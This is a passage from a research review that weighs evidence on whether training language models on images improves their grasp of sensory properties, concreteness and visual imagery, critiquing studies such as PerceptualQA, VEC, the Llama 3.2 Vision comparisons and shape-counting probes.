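Gains could be larger than the 2.32-point average on the topics where images should help most, and the breakdown by topic gives some support for this. Photographs show how bodies are arranged, how rough a pineapple is and what colour mushrooms are, and scores on these topics rose most. Scores on taste and smell, which photographs hardly convey, rose by almost nothing.

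The pattern is suggestive, but the numbers are noisy. The average gain on touch comes largely from the Vicuna pair, which gained 11 points, and the average gain on the body comes largely from the Mistral pair, which gained about 10. Without the Vicuna pair, the average gain on touch falls to less than 2 points, though taste and smell still rank lowest.

The result also depends on which text-only model is used for comparison. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL-7B, which is tuned to follow instructions, with the untuned Qwen2-7B. Against the tuned version of Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 5.90 points higher on the visual questions and 3.63 points lower on the others, which is much closer to what the gradient claim predicts. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because the developers added images and instruction tuning to the same starting model. In a Chinese version of the test,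 Qwen2-VL-7B scored only about one point higher overall than either text-only model.

Adding vision in this way seems to help a little. In most of the pairs, image training comes late and is comparatively brief. The images are mostly still pictures with captions, which show what a thing looks like but seldom what happens when someone turns it over. Yang and colleagues suggest that video, touch sensors and practice in simulated environments might do more. More image training of this kind may not be enough, since the two Qwen2-VL models, whose training had three stages of increasing detail, gained less than the two LLaVA models, though they started from higher scores. Results also vary between model families, and one comparison of Llama models showed a benefit from vision.

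### The same captions with and without pictures

In the matched pairs, the captions could cause a change in either direction. Two earlier studies controlled for this by training models on the same text with and without pictures, but they reached different conclusions.

In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) compared VisualBERT, which learns from captioned photographs, and VideoBERT, which learns from cooking videos and their transcribed speech, with versions trained only on the captions or speech. One test came from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, such as whether to use steel wool or a cotton ball to remove the gloss from furniture. In the most flexible version of the test, video raised accuracy from 62.35% to 63.66%, and photographs raised it from 58.63% to 61.66%. The original BERT scored 60.12%, so training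 on the transcribed speech added 2.23 points, more than the 1.31 points added by the videos.

Other tests measured how a word's vector changes with context. If images help a model represent objects, its vector for "knife" should differ more clearly between sentences about sharp knives and dull ones. Yun and colleagues collected 651 adjective-noun pairs, grouped the noun vectors and checked whether the groups matched the adjectives. Photographs improved the match slightly, while videos made it slightly worse. With or without video, the vectors for "glass" did not separate small glasses from large ones.

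These twins also help explain why VisualBERT scored 8 points lower than BERT on the adjective triples. On four tests of sentence meaning, such as working out who did what to whom, the twin trained on captions alone did worse than BERT, and adding the photographs recovered a little of the loss on three of the four. Captions are short and repetitive compared with the books and encyclopaedia articles that BERT learned from, so VisualBERT's lower score on the triples may come from its captions rather than the photographs.

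In *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect. Their benchmark, VEC, tests models on visible properties, such as colour, shape and size, and on three properties that people learn by handling things: weight (is a hair dryer heavier than a Lego brick?), temperature (is ice colder than water?) and hardness (is talc softer than titanium?). For a controlled comparison, they trained three small models from scratch on captions of the same photographs. Two learned from the captions alone, one by filling gaps as BERT does and the other by predicting the next word as GPT does. The third learned to match the captions to the photographs, as CLIP does. Guessing would score 50%.

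| Trained on the same captions | Visible properties | Weight, temperature and hardness |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-type, text only | 53.02 | 50.38 |
| GPT-type, text only | 59.67 | 52.61 |
| CLIP-type, with photographs | 63.00 | 64.83 |

Making text-only models larger did not close the gap. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 69.87% on visible properties but 55.79% on the other three. BLIP, a vision-language model with 138 million parameters, scored 71.95% on those three. Photographs may help with weight because heavier things are often bigger, and with temperature because heat can leave visible traces. When Li and colleagues gave CLIP frames from a video of ice being heated, the images matched "hot" better as the ice melted.

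The questioning method exaggerates the contrast, however. The BERT-type models answered a yes-or-no question, while the GPT-type models were scored on which of two opposite sentences they gave the higher probability. OPT scored between 50.00% and 50.21% on weight at every model size. Random guesses on 654 items would typically land about two points away from 50%, so OPT probably preferred the same wording, such as "heavier than", whatever the objects were. That preference would hide any information the model has about weight.

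For CLIP, Li and colleagues compared the vector for each object with the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a heavy object" and took the closer object as the answer. They reported results for whichever of two opposite adjectives worked better. For one version of CLIP, they give both results, which are 65.20% with "heavy" and 35.63% with "light-weight", and 59.43% with "soft" and 44.00% with "hard". The averages are 50.4% for weight and 51.7% for hardness, barely better than chance.

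Li and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores to ambiguous wording. When they searched a collection of captioned images for "hard object", they mostly found difficult study materials, and "light-weight" returned lamps and pale colours. Ambiguity explains part of the result, but a score of 36% means that CLIP usually placed the heavier object closer to "light-weight" as well. Some objects may be closer to any phrase of this kind. VEC therefore provides reasonable evidence that photographs contain information about weight and temperature, but it doesn't reliably show how much of that information text-only models lack.

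Li and colleagues also trained a text-only model to imitate CLIP's internal vectors while it learned to predict words. Its score on the three properties rose from 52.61% to 55.99%. They describe this gain as comparable to the 4.46 points OPT gained when made 134 times larger, but both gains leave the models close to chance.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Captions rarely mention what things weigh, so a small model trained only on captions can learn little about weight, and photographs can add a lot. Much of what Yun and colleagues tested, such as who did what to whom, is already clear from the sentences. Neither study shows what images add to a model trained on trillions of words, including tables of melting points and product listings that give weights.

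### The look and sound of words

Readers take in the look and sound of words along with their meaning. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, compare text-only models to Mary in her black-and-white room, because the models have descriptions of letters but have never seen one. Their H-Test has ten tasks. In each, the model gets 50 examples labelled A or B and has to label new ones without being told the rule. In one task, the A examples are palindromes such as "wow". In others, they rhyme, contain a stray capital letter or repeat a word.

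People got every question right. GPT-3.5 averaged 52.3% and Llama 2 70B averaged 44.8%, where guessing would score 50%. More examples and step-by-step reasoning did not help. Lee and Lim also trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 examples per task, but this did not help either.

But the models may lack information about spelling rather than sight. Language models receive text as tokens, and the token for "wow" doesn't show its letters. A model that received text one letter at a time would have the spelling of every word without seeing anything. Some of the tasks don't depend on spelling. A repeated word is as plain in the tokens as on the page, yet none of the six leading text-only models in the main comparison scored above 54% on that task. They seem to have trouble there working out an unstated rule.

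The test includes one matched pair, which shows the largest gain from a text-only to a multimodal model in any of these studies. The text-only Nous Hermes Yi 34B averaged 30.7%, and the LLaVA model built from it averaged 54.9%. Lee and Lim attribute the gain to better instruction following. The text-only model scored far below chance, with only 4% on palindromes, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The LLaVA model did little better than chance. Two larger multimodal models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, scored 76.2% and 75.0%, which Lee and Lim could not explain. Possible causes include images, size and better training on text.

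### Having knowledge and using it

A model can score better because it has gained knowledge or because it has become better at using knowledge it already had. Qin and colleagues designed a study to tell these apart, using facts about categories, such as that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. These are not sensory facts, but the method would work for sensory ones too.

The test uses written descriptions of scenes from an existing set of questions about images. If a description mentions a dog on a surfboard, the first question is whether there are any dogs, and later ones replace "dogs" with "mammals" or "animals". Each question comes with four others about things absent from the scene, such as fruit, and the model gets credit only if it answers all five correctly. Random yes-or-no answers would earn credit about 3% of the time. The vision-language model did better in six of the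 seven pairs, although the test included no pictures. Excluding the two Llama pairs, whose language weights should be identical, it did better in four of five.

The next step was to look for a difference in the knowledge itself, in three ways:

1. They asked directly whether a cat is an animal, a vehicle or a fruit. Most pairs did about equally well.
2. They ran a representational similarity analysis on vectors that do not depend on any particular sentence. The correlation between the two members of each pair was at least 0.95, and both matched a standard reference hierarchy about equally well.
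3. They checked whether "dog" was closer to "mammal" than to unrelated words by a wider margin in the vision-language models. It was not in any pair.

Qin and colleagues then examined the vectors that the models computed while answering, but only for the Qwen2.5 pair. Both models tended to answer correctly when the vector for "dog" in the description was close to the vector for "mammal" in the question, compared with the decoys, but this relationship was stronger in the vision-language model. Its vectors for whole questions also separated true categories from false ones more cleanly. Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training left the model's knowledge of categories largely unchanged but improved its use of that knowledge. For example, a text-only model might correctly classify dogs as mammals when asked directly, but fail to apply this when a question about mammals follows a paragraph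 about a dog.

This matters for PerceptualQA, where a gain of 2 points could equally come from better use of sensory knowledge as from more of it. Fully separating the two would take the same steps for sensory facts: asking the model directly whether pineapples are rough, comparing its vectors for "pineapple" and "rough" outside any sentence, and only then comparing them inside a question.

The study does not show that pictures caused the improvement, because vision-language models also get a lot of practice answering questions about scenes. Three of the seven had trained on the set of image questions from which Qin and colleagues built their test. The researchers ruled out memorised answers by removing the scene descriptions, after which most of the models scored not far above chance. But practice at this kind of question could still help, and written scenes might provide that practice as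 well as photographs do.

One further analysis suggests that training on images may matter. The Qwen2.5 vision-language model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as the horse family, than on categories whose members look different, such as animals. The estimated effect of visual similarity was 0.52 for this model and 0.23 for its text-only twin, and only the first was statistically significant. But the difference between the two effects is only slightly larger than its standard error, so visual similarity may affect both models equally.

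## Concreteness in models with and without vision

Yang and colleagues found that adding vision raised scores on questions about the senses by only about two points, too little to show reliably which topics gained most. Researchers can run a larger version of this test with concreteness, because published ratings cover tens of thousands of words. A photograph can show a spoon but not a reason, so if images supply content that text lacks, training on them should help a model more with the word "spoon" than with "reason".

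A weakness of the test is that captions use concrete words such as "spoon" far more often than abstract words such as "reason", so training on the captions alone could produce a larger gain on concrete words.

### Four differences between Llama models

In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built from them (11 and 90 billion), using text-only prompts for all four. They report four differences.

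On 12,260 questions from seven benchmarks, the vision models were more accurate than the text-only models, with 77.5% correct against 68.0% in the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% in the larger. Roy and colleagues scored each question's concreteness by averaging the ratings of its words. The gap between the models was widest on the most concrete questions, but according to the team's poster, it widened with each step up in concreteness only in the smaller pair.

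The second difference is in how spread out the vectors are for words of similar concreteness. The researchers averaged each word's last-layer vectors over all its occurrences and sorted the words into five groups by concreteness. They used t-SNE, a method for drawing long vectors as points on a flat map, and measured how spread out each group was. Every group was at least slightly tighter in the vision models.

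The third is in attention, the step in which a model updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. The weights in the mix add up to 1, and their entropy, −Σ a ln a, measures how widely they are spread. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39. Roy and colleagues expected concrete words to have lower entropy because people rely more on context to understand abstract words. The correlation between concreteness and entropy, averaged over layers, was −0.12 in the smaller text-only model and −0.16 in its vision counterpart. In the larger pair, it was −0.02 without vision and −0.10 with it.

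Finally, the researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of the two larger models to rate the concreteness of the words in the questions. They compared these ratings with people's using a divergence measure that is zero when two distributions match. The vision model's ratings diverged slightly less on average (9.4, against 10.1 for the text-only model), and they showed a clearer trend toward matching people's as words became more concrete.

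### Frozen weights

These results are puzzling because Meta added vision without changing the language model, so both models in a pair should give the same answers to text-only prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, says that the text model's weights stayed frozen during both the main training on image-text pairs and the later fine-tuning. It lists guaranteed unchanged performance on text-only tasks as an advantage of this design. The report describes models still in development, but Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) confirms that the released models were made the same way and calls them "a drop-in replacement for Llama 3.1 models".

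The added layers come after every fourth original layer and are inactive when there is no image. Without these layers, the smaller vision model in the user's Hugging Face repository has exactly the same structure as Llama 3.1 8B.

Roy and colleagues do not mention the frozen weights in the published version. They describe the comparison as a test of what visual training does to a language model, and they interpret the attention results as evidence that this training significantly alters the model's internal processing. If Meta's description is accurate, the training cannot have altered that processing, because the language model's weights did not change.

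*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gave a frozen text-only model of 743 billion parameters strong visual ability by training only an adapter of about 50 million parameters. A model's ability to process images is therefore not evidence that its handling of text has changed.

The published tables contain some clues to what caused the differences. In the smaller pair, the correlation between concreteness and entropy already differs in the second layer (−0.32 for the text-only model and −0.28 for the vision model). The added layers all come later, so they can't have caused this, even if they were active. The remaining possible causes are the weights, the input and the software.

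The two models in the smaller pair received different words in at least one analysis. An appendix counts the words in each concreteness group, and the counts add up to 8,000 for both models. But every group's count differs between the models, so the two sets of words can't have been the same. The most concrete group, for example, has 1,388 words for one model and 1,370 for the other.

The accuracy scores contain another clue.

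| Benchmark | 8B text | 11B vision | 70B text | 90B vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 35.3 | 71.9 | 54.0 | 74.5 |
| Social IQA (feelings and motives) | 64.4 | 71.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.4 | 63.3 | 69.9 | 78.9 |
| BoolQ (reading a passage) | 76.2 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.5 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
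| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 65.7 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 86.5 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 93.9 |

PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%. The smaller text-only model scored 35.3% on 1,000 questions, which is too low to be bad luck and probably means that it often failed to give a usable answer. PIQA makes up 8% of the questions but accounts for 31% of the smaller vision model's extra correct answers. Since PIQA is about household objects, many of its questions probably count as highly concrete. A problem with answer format could therefore look like a benefit of vision for concrete questions.

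In the larger pair, about a third of the extra correct answers came from Social IQA, although the gradient claim predicts the biggest gains elsewhere. Social questions can also get high concreteness scores simply because they contain names. Roy and colleagues gave names missing from the norms the maximum rating of 5, so including Maria's name in a question about how she felt raises the question's score.

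The exact cause of the difference is unknown. Qin and colleagues also found higher text scores for the vision versions in two Llama pairs, so the released models may differ in some way that Meta's documents don't describe. Comparing the published weights would show whether they do. Until someone explains the difference, the Llama results are poor evidence about the effects of images.

### Cosine distance on a t-SNE map

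The clustering result would be weak evidence even if the weights had changed. t-SNE is designed to keep each word close to its nearest neighbours, but it doesn't reliably preserve longer distances. The position of the whole map is also arbitrary, yet cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) depends entirely on direction from the point (0, 0).

Two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a t-SNE map have a cosine distance of 1, because they are at right angles as seen from (0, 0). Shifting the whole map by 10 in both directions moves them to (11, 10) and (10, 11), which reduces their cosine distance to 0.005. The shifted map is exactly as good as the original, because t-SNE uses only the distances between points.

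Software usually centres the map on (0, 0), which prevents this problem but makes cosine distance depend mostly on whether two words lie on the same side of the centre. Words at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) almost touch but have the largest possible cosine distance, 2, while the cosine distance between words at (1, 0) and (50, 0) is 0, even though they are far apart.

The published version acknowledges that the main analysis used the map, and it adds the same measurement on the original vectors for the smaller pair of models. It says the finding still holds, but the added measurement confirms only that the vision model's groups are tighter. The table uses the published figures to show how much lower the average cosine distance within each group is in the vision model than in the text-only model.

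| Concreteness group | Fall on the t-SNE map | Fall in the original vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most abstract) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 5 (most concrete) | 0.10 | 0.07 |

In the original vectors, the effect shrinks steadily as words become more concrete, the opposite of what the gradient claim predicts. Even on the map, it is slightly larger for the most abstract words than for the most concrete ones, although Roy and colleagues write that it is largest for the most concrete. The vision model's vectors may simply all point in more similar directions, which would tighten any group of words.

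The other two results also have problems. Roy and colleagues repeated the attention analysis on Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL and report in an appendix that they found no significant gap between them, although the paper's limitations section says that this pair replicated the finding. They suggest that the Chinese text in Qwen's training explains the lack of a gap. But Qwen2-VL's developers did update the language model while training it on images, so images could have caused a gap in this pair. By Meta's account, they could not have caused the gap found in the other pairs.

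The prompt for the ratings specified a scale from 1 to 7, whereas people had used 1 to 5, and the paper mentions no conversion. This makes the divergence scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the vision model did better, since both models received the same prompt.

### Models trained on captions or video

Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) controlled the training much more tightly in an earlier study, *Grounded and Well-rounded*. They trained hundreds of small models, each with about 64 million parameters, to write English captions for short videos. Some models were given another English caption of the same video, some a Chinese caption and some the video itself. Existing networks had already converted the captions and videos into vectors, and the new models learned everything else from scratch. All of them learned to produce the same English captions, so a difference between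 them can't be explained by some models having had more practice with concrete words.

Better models might also separate concrete words from abstract ones more cleanly, whatever their input. To rule this out, Mickus and colleagues varied how long they trained the models and how much noise they added to the input, then picked 40 models of each kind with closely matched accuracy.

In 88% of comparisons, two models trained on the same kind of input still agreed more often than two trained on different inputs, where 50% would mean no difference. The more relevant figure is for models that had learned to work from either a caption or a video and were tested on captions alone, and it was only 52%. Training on video had a very small effect on how these models handled text.

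The researchers then took the 1,000 most concrete and 1,000 most abstract words in Brysbaert and colleagues' norms and measured how well each model's vectors separated the two sets. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when each group is tightly clustered and far from the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap.

| Training input | Starting vectors | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| English captions | 0.021 | 0.054 |
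| Chinese captions | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| Video | 0.026 | 0.049 |

Video improved the separation between concrete and abstract words in the starting vectors and reduced it in the last layer. These differences were statistically significant, but every score was close to zero, so the two groups overlapped almost completely in all the models. Mickus and colleagues note that concreteness does not seem to be the main factor organising the vectors. Captions of short videos rarely contain highly abstract words, so the models probably had little chance to learn good vectors for the abstract half of the list.

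### Which words move

In *Leverage Points in Modality Shifts*, Tikhonov, Bylinina and Paperno (2023) tested concreteness against other explanations. They collected about 13,000 pairs of nouns, such as "page" and "article", and described them by 46 properties. These included concreteness, how positive or negative a word is, whether it names an animal, a food or a feeling, and whether the two words are synonyms or opposites.

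For each pair of nouns, they divided the cosine distance in one model by the distance in another. If "page" and "article" were 0.2 apart in a text-only model and 0.4 in CLIP, for example, the ratio would show that the two words are relatively farther apart in CLIP. They ranked all the pairs by this ratio and used regression to see which properties predicted the ranking.

Concreteness was the best single predictor of how much CLIP and text-only models disagreed, but it explained only 2% to 12% of the variation in the published comparisons. Adding word frequency and noun category raised the total to at most 21%.

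How the researchers obtained the vectors mattered as much as which model they used. Concreteness explained 12% of the variation when they gave multilingual BERT each word on its own, but only 2% when they averaged its last-layer vectors over ten sentences. Whether a word's meaning is positive or negative also had a small but fairly consistent effect, which is harder to explain by what photographs show.

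In a control comparison, concreteness explained more of the disagreement between text-only and multimodal models than of the disagreement between two text-only models, so the effect doesn't come only from comparing two different models. However, CLIP also learned from different text (captions, which contain mostly concrete words) and for a different task. Tikhonov and colleagues deliberately compared models only with each other, so their results don't show whether CLIP's vectors for concrete words are better or just different.

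### A benefit on concrete pairs only

In *Word Representation Learning in Multimodal Pre-Trained Transformers* (2021), Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández compared BERT with five multimodal models based on it. They averaged each word's vectors over many sentences and checked whether the cosine similarities between words matched people's ratings of how similar or related the words are. They used five standard sets of word pairs, then repeated the analysis on the pairs in which both words had a concreteness of at least 4 out of 5. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings for BERT and for the best multimodal model on each set.

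| Word pairs | BERT, all | Best multimodal, all | BERT, concrete | Best multimodal, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.832 | 0.871 |
| WordSim353 | 0.710 | 0.682 | 0.614 | 0.661 |
| SimLex999 | 0.519 | 0.488 | 0.486 | 0.575 |
| MEN | 0.737 | 0.807 | 0.737 | 0.815 |
| SimVerb3500 (verbs) | 0.403 | 0.393 | 0.135 | 0.153 |

BERT scored highest on three of the five full datasets, but a multimodal model scored highest on every concrete subset. The two full datasets where BERT did not score highest, RG65 and MEN, are also the most concrete. Comparing BERT with the best of five multimodal models gives the multimodal models an advantage, but all five outperformed BERT on the concrete pairs in SimLex999 and MEN. Only one did so on the concrete pairs in WordSim353. Every model performed poorly on concrete verbs.

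Individual word pairs suggest how images can help or harm. People consider "creator" and "maker" very similar, and BERT placed them close together, but the multimodal models placed them farther apart. In the captions, a creator is usually a person and a maker is usually a machine. The multimodal models did better on "bakery" and "zebra", which BERT placed moderately close together and they placed farther apart.

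Four of the five multimodal models received a picture with each sentence during the test, so their advantage may come more from those pictures than from what they had learned about the words. The fifth, Vokenization, is a fairer comparison because it received only text in the test, though in training it had learned to associate each token with a related image. On concrete pairs, it scored clearly higher than BERT in MEN (0.815 to 0.737) and slightly higher in RG65 and SimLex999, and the two were level in WordSim353. Vokenization trained on less text than BERT, so the amount of text can't explain its higher scores. However, it may have trained on some of the captions that Pezzelle and colleagues used to compute the vectors.

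### Where the four studies agree

All four studies connect visual training with how a model represents concrete and abstract words, but not all find that concrete words benefit most. The evidence that they do comes mainly from Pezzelle and colleagues, because the frozen weights undermine the Llama results. Tikhonov and colleagues find that concreteness predicts where the vectors differ, but they don't show which vectors are better. In the most tightly controlled study, by Mickus and colleagues, the effect is tiny and changes direction between layers.

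The gradient claim therefore has modest support, all of it from small, older models. There is almost no evidence on concreteness for large language models. Roy and colleagues propose repeating their analyses on other pairs, such as OLMo and Molmo. Such a study would need a pair whose language weights changed during visual training, and would have to measure the original vectors of the same words in both models. It would also need a third model trained on the captions without the pictures, since extra training on words like "spoon" might account for any gain.

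## Whether models picture what they read

Someone who reads "The egg was in the skillet" can picture an egg without its shell, though the sentence doesn't mention a shell. If training on images gives language models a similar ability, it should help them most with text about things that are easier to see than to work out from words.

Singh and colleagues distinguish two possible results of multimodal training. A model with weak multimodality can answer questions about an image but handles text exactly as a text-only model would. A model with strong multimodality also forms vision-like vectors from text alone, so it does better on verbal problems that a picture would make easier, such as geometry questions. The distinction matters for the sensory grounding hypothesis because a model with a fuller concept of "rectangle" should be able to use it when reading the word as well as when processing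 a picture.

### Counting shapes from code

Singh and colleagues tested for strong multimodality using short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, with the lines in random order. In this invented example, the four numbers give the horizontal and vertical position of a line's start, then of its end.

```
draw.line([14, 3, 12, 3])
draw.line([1, 0, 5, 2])
draw.line([10, 0, 16, 0])
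draw.line([4, 4, 0, 2])
draw.line([12, 3, 10, 0])
draw.line([0, 2, 1, 0])
draw.line([16, 0, 14, 3])
draw.line([5, 2, 4, 4])
```

A model working from the code has to find lines that share an end. The line from (1, 0) to (5, 2) continues to (4, 4), then to (0, 2) and back to (1, 0), which closes one shape. The remaining four lines close another. Both shapes have four sides, so the model must also check an angle. Two lines meet at a right angle if the product of their horizontal movements and the product of their vertical movements add up to zero:

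- In the shape that starts at (1, 0), one line moves 4 across and 2 down, and the next moves −1 across and 2 down. The sum is 4 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 0, so the shape is a rectangle.
- In the shape that starts at (10, 0), one line moves 6 across and 0 down, and the next moves −2 across and 3 down. The sum is 6 × (−2) + 0 × 3 = −12, so the shape is a trapezium.

One corner is enough to tell the two kinds of shape apart because the trapeziums in the test are symmetrical and have no right angles. Anyone who sees the drawing doesn't need any of this reasoning. The real programs drew up to eight shapes, many of them rotated, and a model got credit only if it counted both kinds correctly.

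Singh and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with its vision-language version, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral, the vision-language model built from it. The vision-language models did well when given the drawing but far worse when given the code, about as badly as their text-only counterparts. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't change this. Reasoning did help the largest Qwen model count all the shapes, which only requires finding closed loops. The models mostly failed to tell rectangles from trapeziums, the task where a picture would help most.

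Since arithmetic can solve the task, a high score on the code would not prove that a model pictures anything. Generating pictures can even lower a model's score. OpenAI's o3 model averaged 3.13 out of 5 on McCarty and Morales's letter-and-shape task, but 2.77 when it also generated an image at each step and used the images to answer. People may not need pictures for such tasks either. Those with aphantasia, who report no mental imagery, do almost as well as others on imagery tasks, and the participants in this study who reported stronger imagery tended to do slightly worse. The comparison within each pair is therefore more informative than the scores. Training on images did not improve how the Qwen and Mistral models count shapes, whatever method they use.

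### Searching the vectors for a picture

A model might form picture-like vectors from the code but be unable to use them to count. Singh and colleagues looked for such vectors with two kinds of probe, using 12,000 programs and their drawings.

The linear probes predict the number of each shape from the average of a model's vectors for a program.

The contrastive probe tests more directly for a resemblance to pictures. It pairs the model's vector for each program with a vector for the drawing, computed by DINOv2, an image model trained without text. Two linear projections, one for programs and one for drawings, map the vectors into a common space and learn to match programs to drawings as CLIP matches captions to images. The probe then has to pick the right drawing for each program from a batch of 256. A linear projection can rotate and stretch vectors but can't compute the geometry, so a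 high score means much of the drawing's structure was already present in the model's vectors.

Both probes did clearly better on the trained models than on models with random weights, especially in the middle layers. The trained models therefore extract some information about the shapes from the code. But the probes generally did no better on the vision-language models than on the text-only models. The contrastive probe gave the same result with a different image model and with ordinary photographs and captions, so the unusual drawings don't explain the lack of a difference.

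### Learning to predict the picture

Text-only training might already teach a model everything it can learn about shapes from code. Singh and colleagues tested this with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own response to an image. They started with two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 vision-language model.

1. The teacher receives only the drawing, and its weights stay fixed.
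2. The student receives only the code for that drawing.
3. Both inputs end with the same token, which marks the start of the model's answer. The researchers compare the two copies' vectors for this token at every layer.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the squared differences between the vectors.

Neither copy received a question or the correct counts during this training, and no drawing had more than four shapes. On the counting test afterwards, which had up to eight shapes per drawing, the student usually did better than both the original vision-language model and the text-only model, even on drawings with more than four shapes. The gains were large when the prompt only described the task and modest when it included worked examples. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell slightly, from 72.49% to 70.14%.

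The usual way of adding vision therefore leaves something useful unlearned. It is less clear whether the student now pictures the shapes. The teacher's vectors encode how many shapes of each kind the drawing contains, so a student that copies them gets the answers indirectly. Training another copy on the same programs, with the counts as plain labels, would show whether the teacher's vectors provide anything beyond the counts. The student was also trained on only one kind of drawing, so it may be no better at picturing an egg in a skillet.

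Kim and colleagues use a similar idea for ordinary text questions. They add a module that predicts image-like vectors from the text and feeds them into a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed. This made the model more accurate and its confidence a better guide to whether it was right, including on benchmarks new to it. But they trace the model's original problem with text questions largely to a mismatch between training with images and answering without them, so the module may help partly by restoring a familiar kind of input, regardless of what the vectors depict. *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) intervenes earlier, by bringing a language model's vectors closer to those of image models during training.

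### What a sentence implies

Shape counting requires more precise geometry than most readers picture. Jones and colleagues tested a less demanding ability in four preregistered experiments adapted from human tests of embodied simulation, such as the one with the hammered nail.

Each item had two sentences and two pictures or sounds. For example, one sentence placed an eagle in the sky, where its wings would be spread, and the other placed it in a nest, where they would be folded. If a model's vector for the sky sentence reflects the shape of the wings, it should be more similar to the vector for the picture of spread wings than to the one for folded wings. The main model was ImageBind, which also handles sound. It is built on CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, so images could influence its vectors for sentences.

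To find out where the model failed, the researchers also wrote plain descriptions, such as "The nail was horizontal". They compared these with the original sentences, then with the pictures and sounds. The table shows where ImageBind favoured the correct match by a statistically significant margin.

| Implied feature | Sentence to picture or sound | Sentence to plain description | Plain description to picture or sound |
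|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orientation | No | No | Yes |
| Apparent size | No | No | No |
| Volume | No | No | No |

Sentences matched pictures most reliably for shape, which also showed an effect in all three CLIP models tested. Only the largest CLIP model showed an effect for colour, and ImageBind is built on that model, so their colour results are hardly independent. The study had only 12 sets of sentences and pictures for colour, so it could easily have missed real effects. The differences in cosine similarity were tiny, around 0.01.

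The result for orientation shows most clearly that the process fails at inference. ImageBind could match "The nail was horizontal" to the right picture, so it had information about what horizontal nails look like, but it did not infer from a sentence about a nail hammered into a wall that the nail was horizontal. Jones and Trott (2024), in *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, had already found the same pattern. All four of their models matched pictures to orientations stated outright, but none did so reliably when the orientation was only implied.

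Contrastive training could produce the effect for shape without anything like imagination. Eagles in photographs of the sky usually have their wings spread, so a model can learn to associate the word "sky" in a caption with that shape. Orientation is harder to learn this way because it changes with the camera angle. Jones and colleagues say the positive results could mean either that the human effect doesn't require simulation or that associations of this kind are how simulation works.

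They also gave the sentences and plain descriptions to GPT-2 and BERT, which had learned from text alone, and found no effect for any feature. But ImageBind's overall effect was not significantly larger than GPT-2's, so these results don't establish that images are necessary. Both text-only models are also old and small. A newer one might correctly answer that the nail is horizontal even if cosine similarity between its vectors did not show the link.

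Reaction times suggest that the implied details matter more to people than to these models. People were about 47 milliseconds slower when the picture or sound did not match the sentence. ImageBind's similarities helped predict reaction times only for shape, and even then they didn't account for the whole delay. Integrating words and images more closely did not consistently make a model more like people. ViLT, which processes both together in one network, predicted reaction times for shape better than CLIP did, although it had trained on about 4 million image-caption pairs and CLIP on 400 million. BridgeTower, which also integrates the two more closely than CLIP, did worse than either.

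### Turning a word's vector into an image

The Jones experiments used pictures supplied by the researchers, but Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, generated theirs using a vision-language model's own vectors. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took its vector at a chosen layer and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. They started with a plain grey image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels until the image's vector at the same layer pointed in a similar direction. Finally, they asked GPT-5 what the image showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the vision-language model's vectors for the word and for pictures of the planet must have something in common.

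Earlier studies had found such correspondence mainly in the middle and late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, it was already present in the first. When the researchers told GPT-5 the category, it recognised more than half of the animals in images from that layer, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Guessing would score 25% on seasons, since there are only four. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, about 45% of them. The list included five sensory words, "loud", "silent", "smooth", "rough" and "sweet", and the early layers produced recognisable images for about a quarter of them.

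A failure proves little, because the method might miss a correspondence that exists. For example, recognition fell to near zero in Gemma's middle layers, but not in those of another model, InternVL 3. Some successes are also weak evidence, because the image contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing. This was especially common among the objects and cities that GPT-5 recognised without a hint. An image of the word "Paris" shows that the model can read, but not whether its vector for "Paris" reflects how the city looks.

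### How shared vectors can go unused

A vision-language model can't use what it learned from pictures when it reads code, even if words and pictures already correspond in the first layer. One reason may be that training makes the vectors for pictures more like those for words but changes the word vectors little. A word's vector in the first layer is still close to its vector in the starting table, which text-only training had already shaped. The connecting network can make a picture of a dog usable by giving it a vector similar to that of the word "dog", without changing the word's vector.

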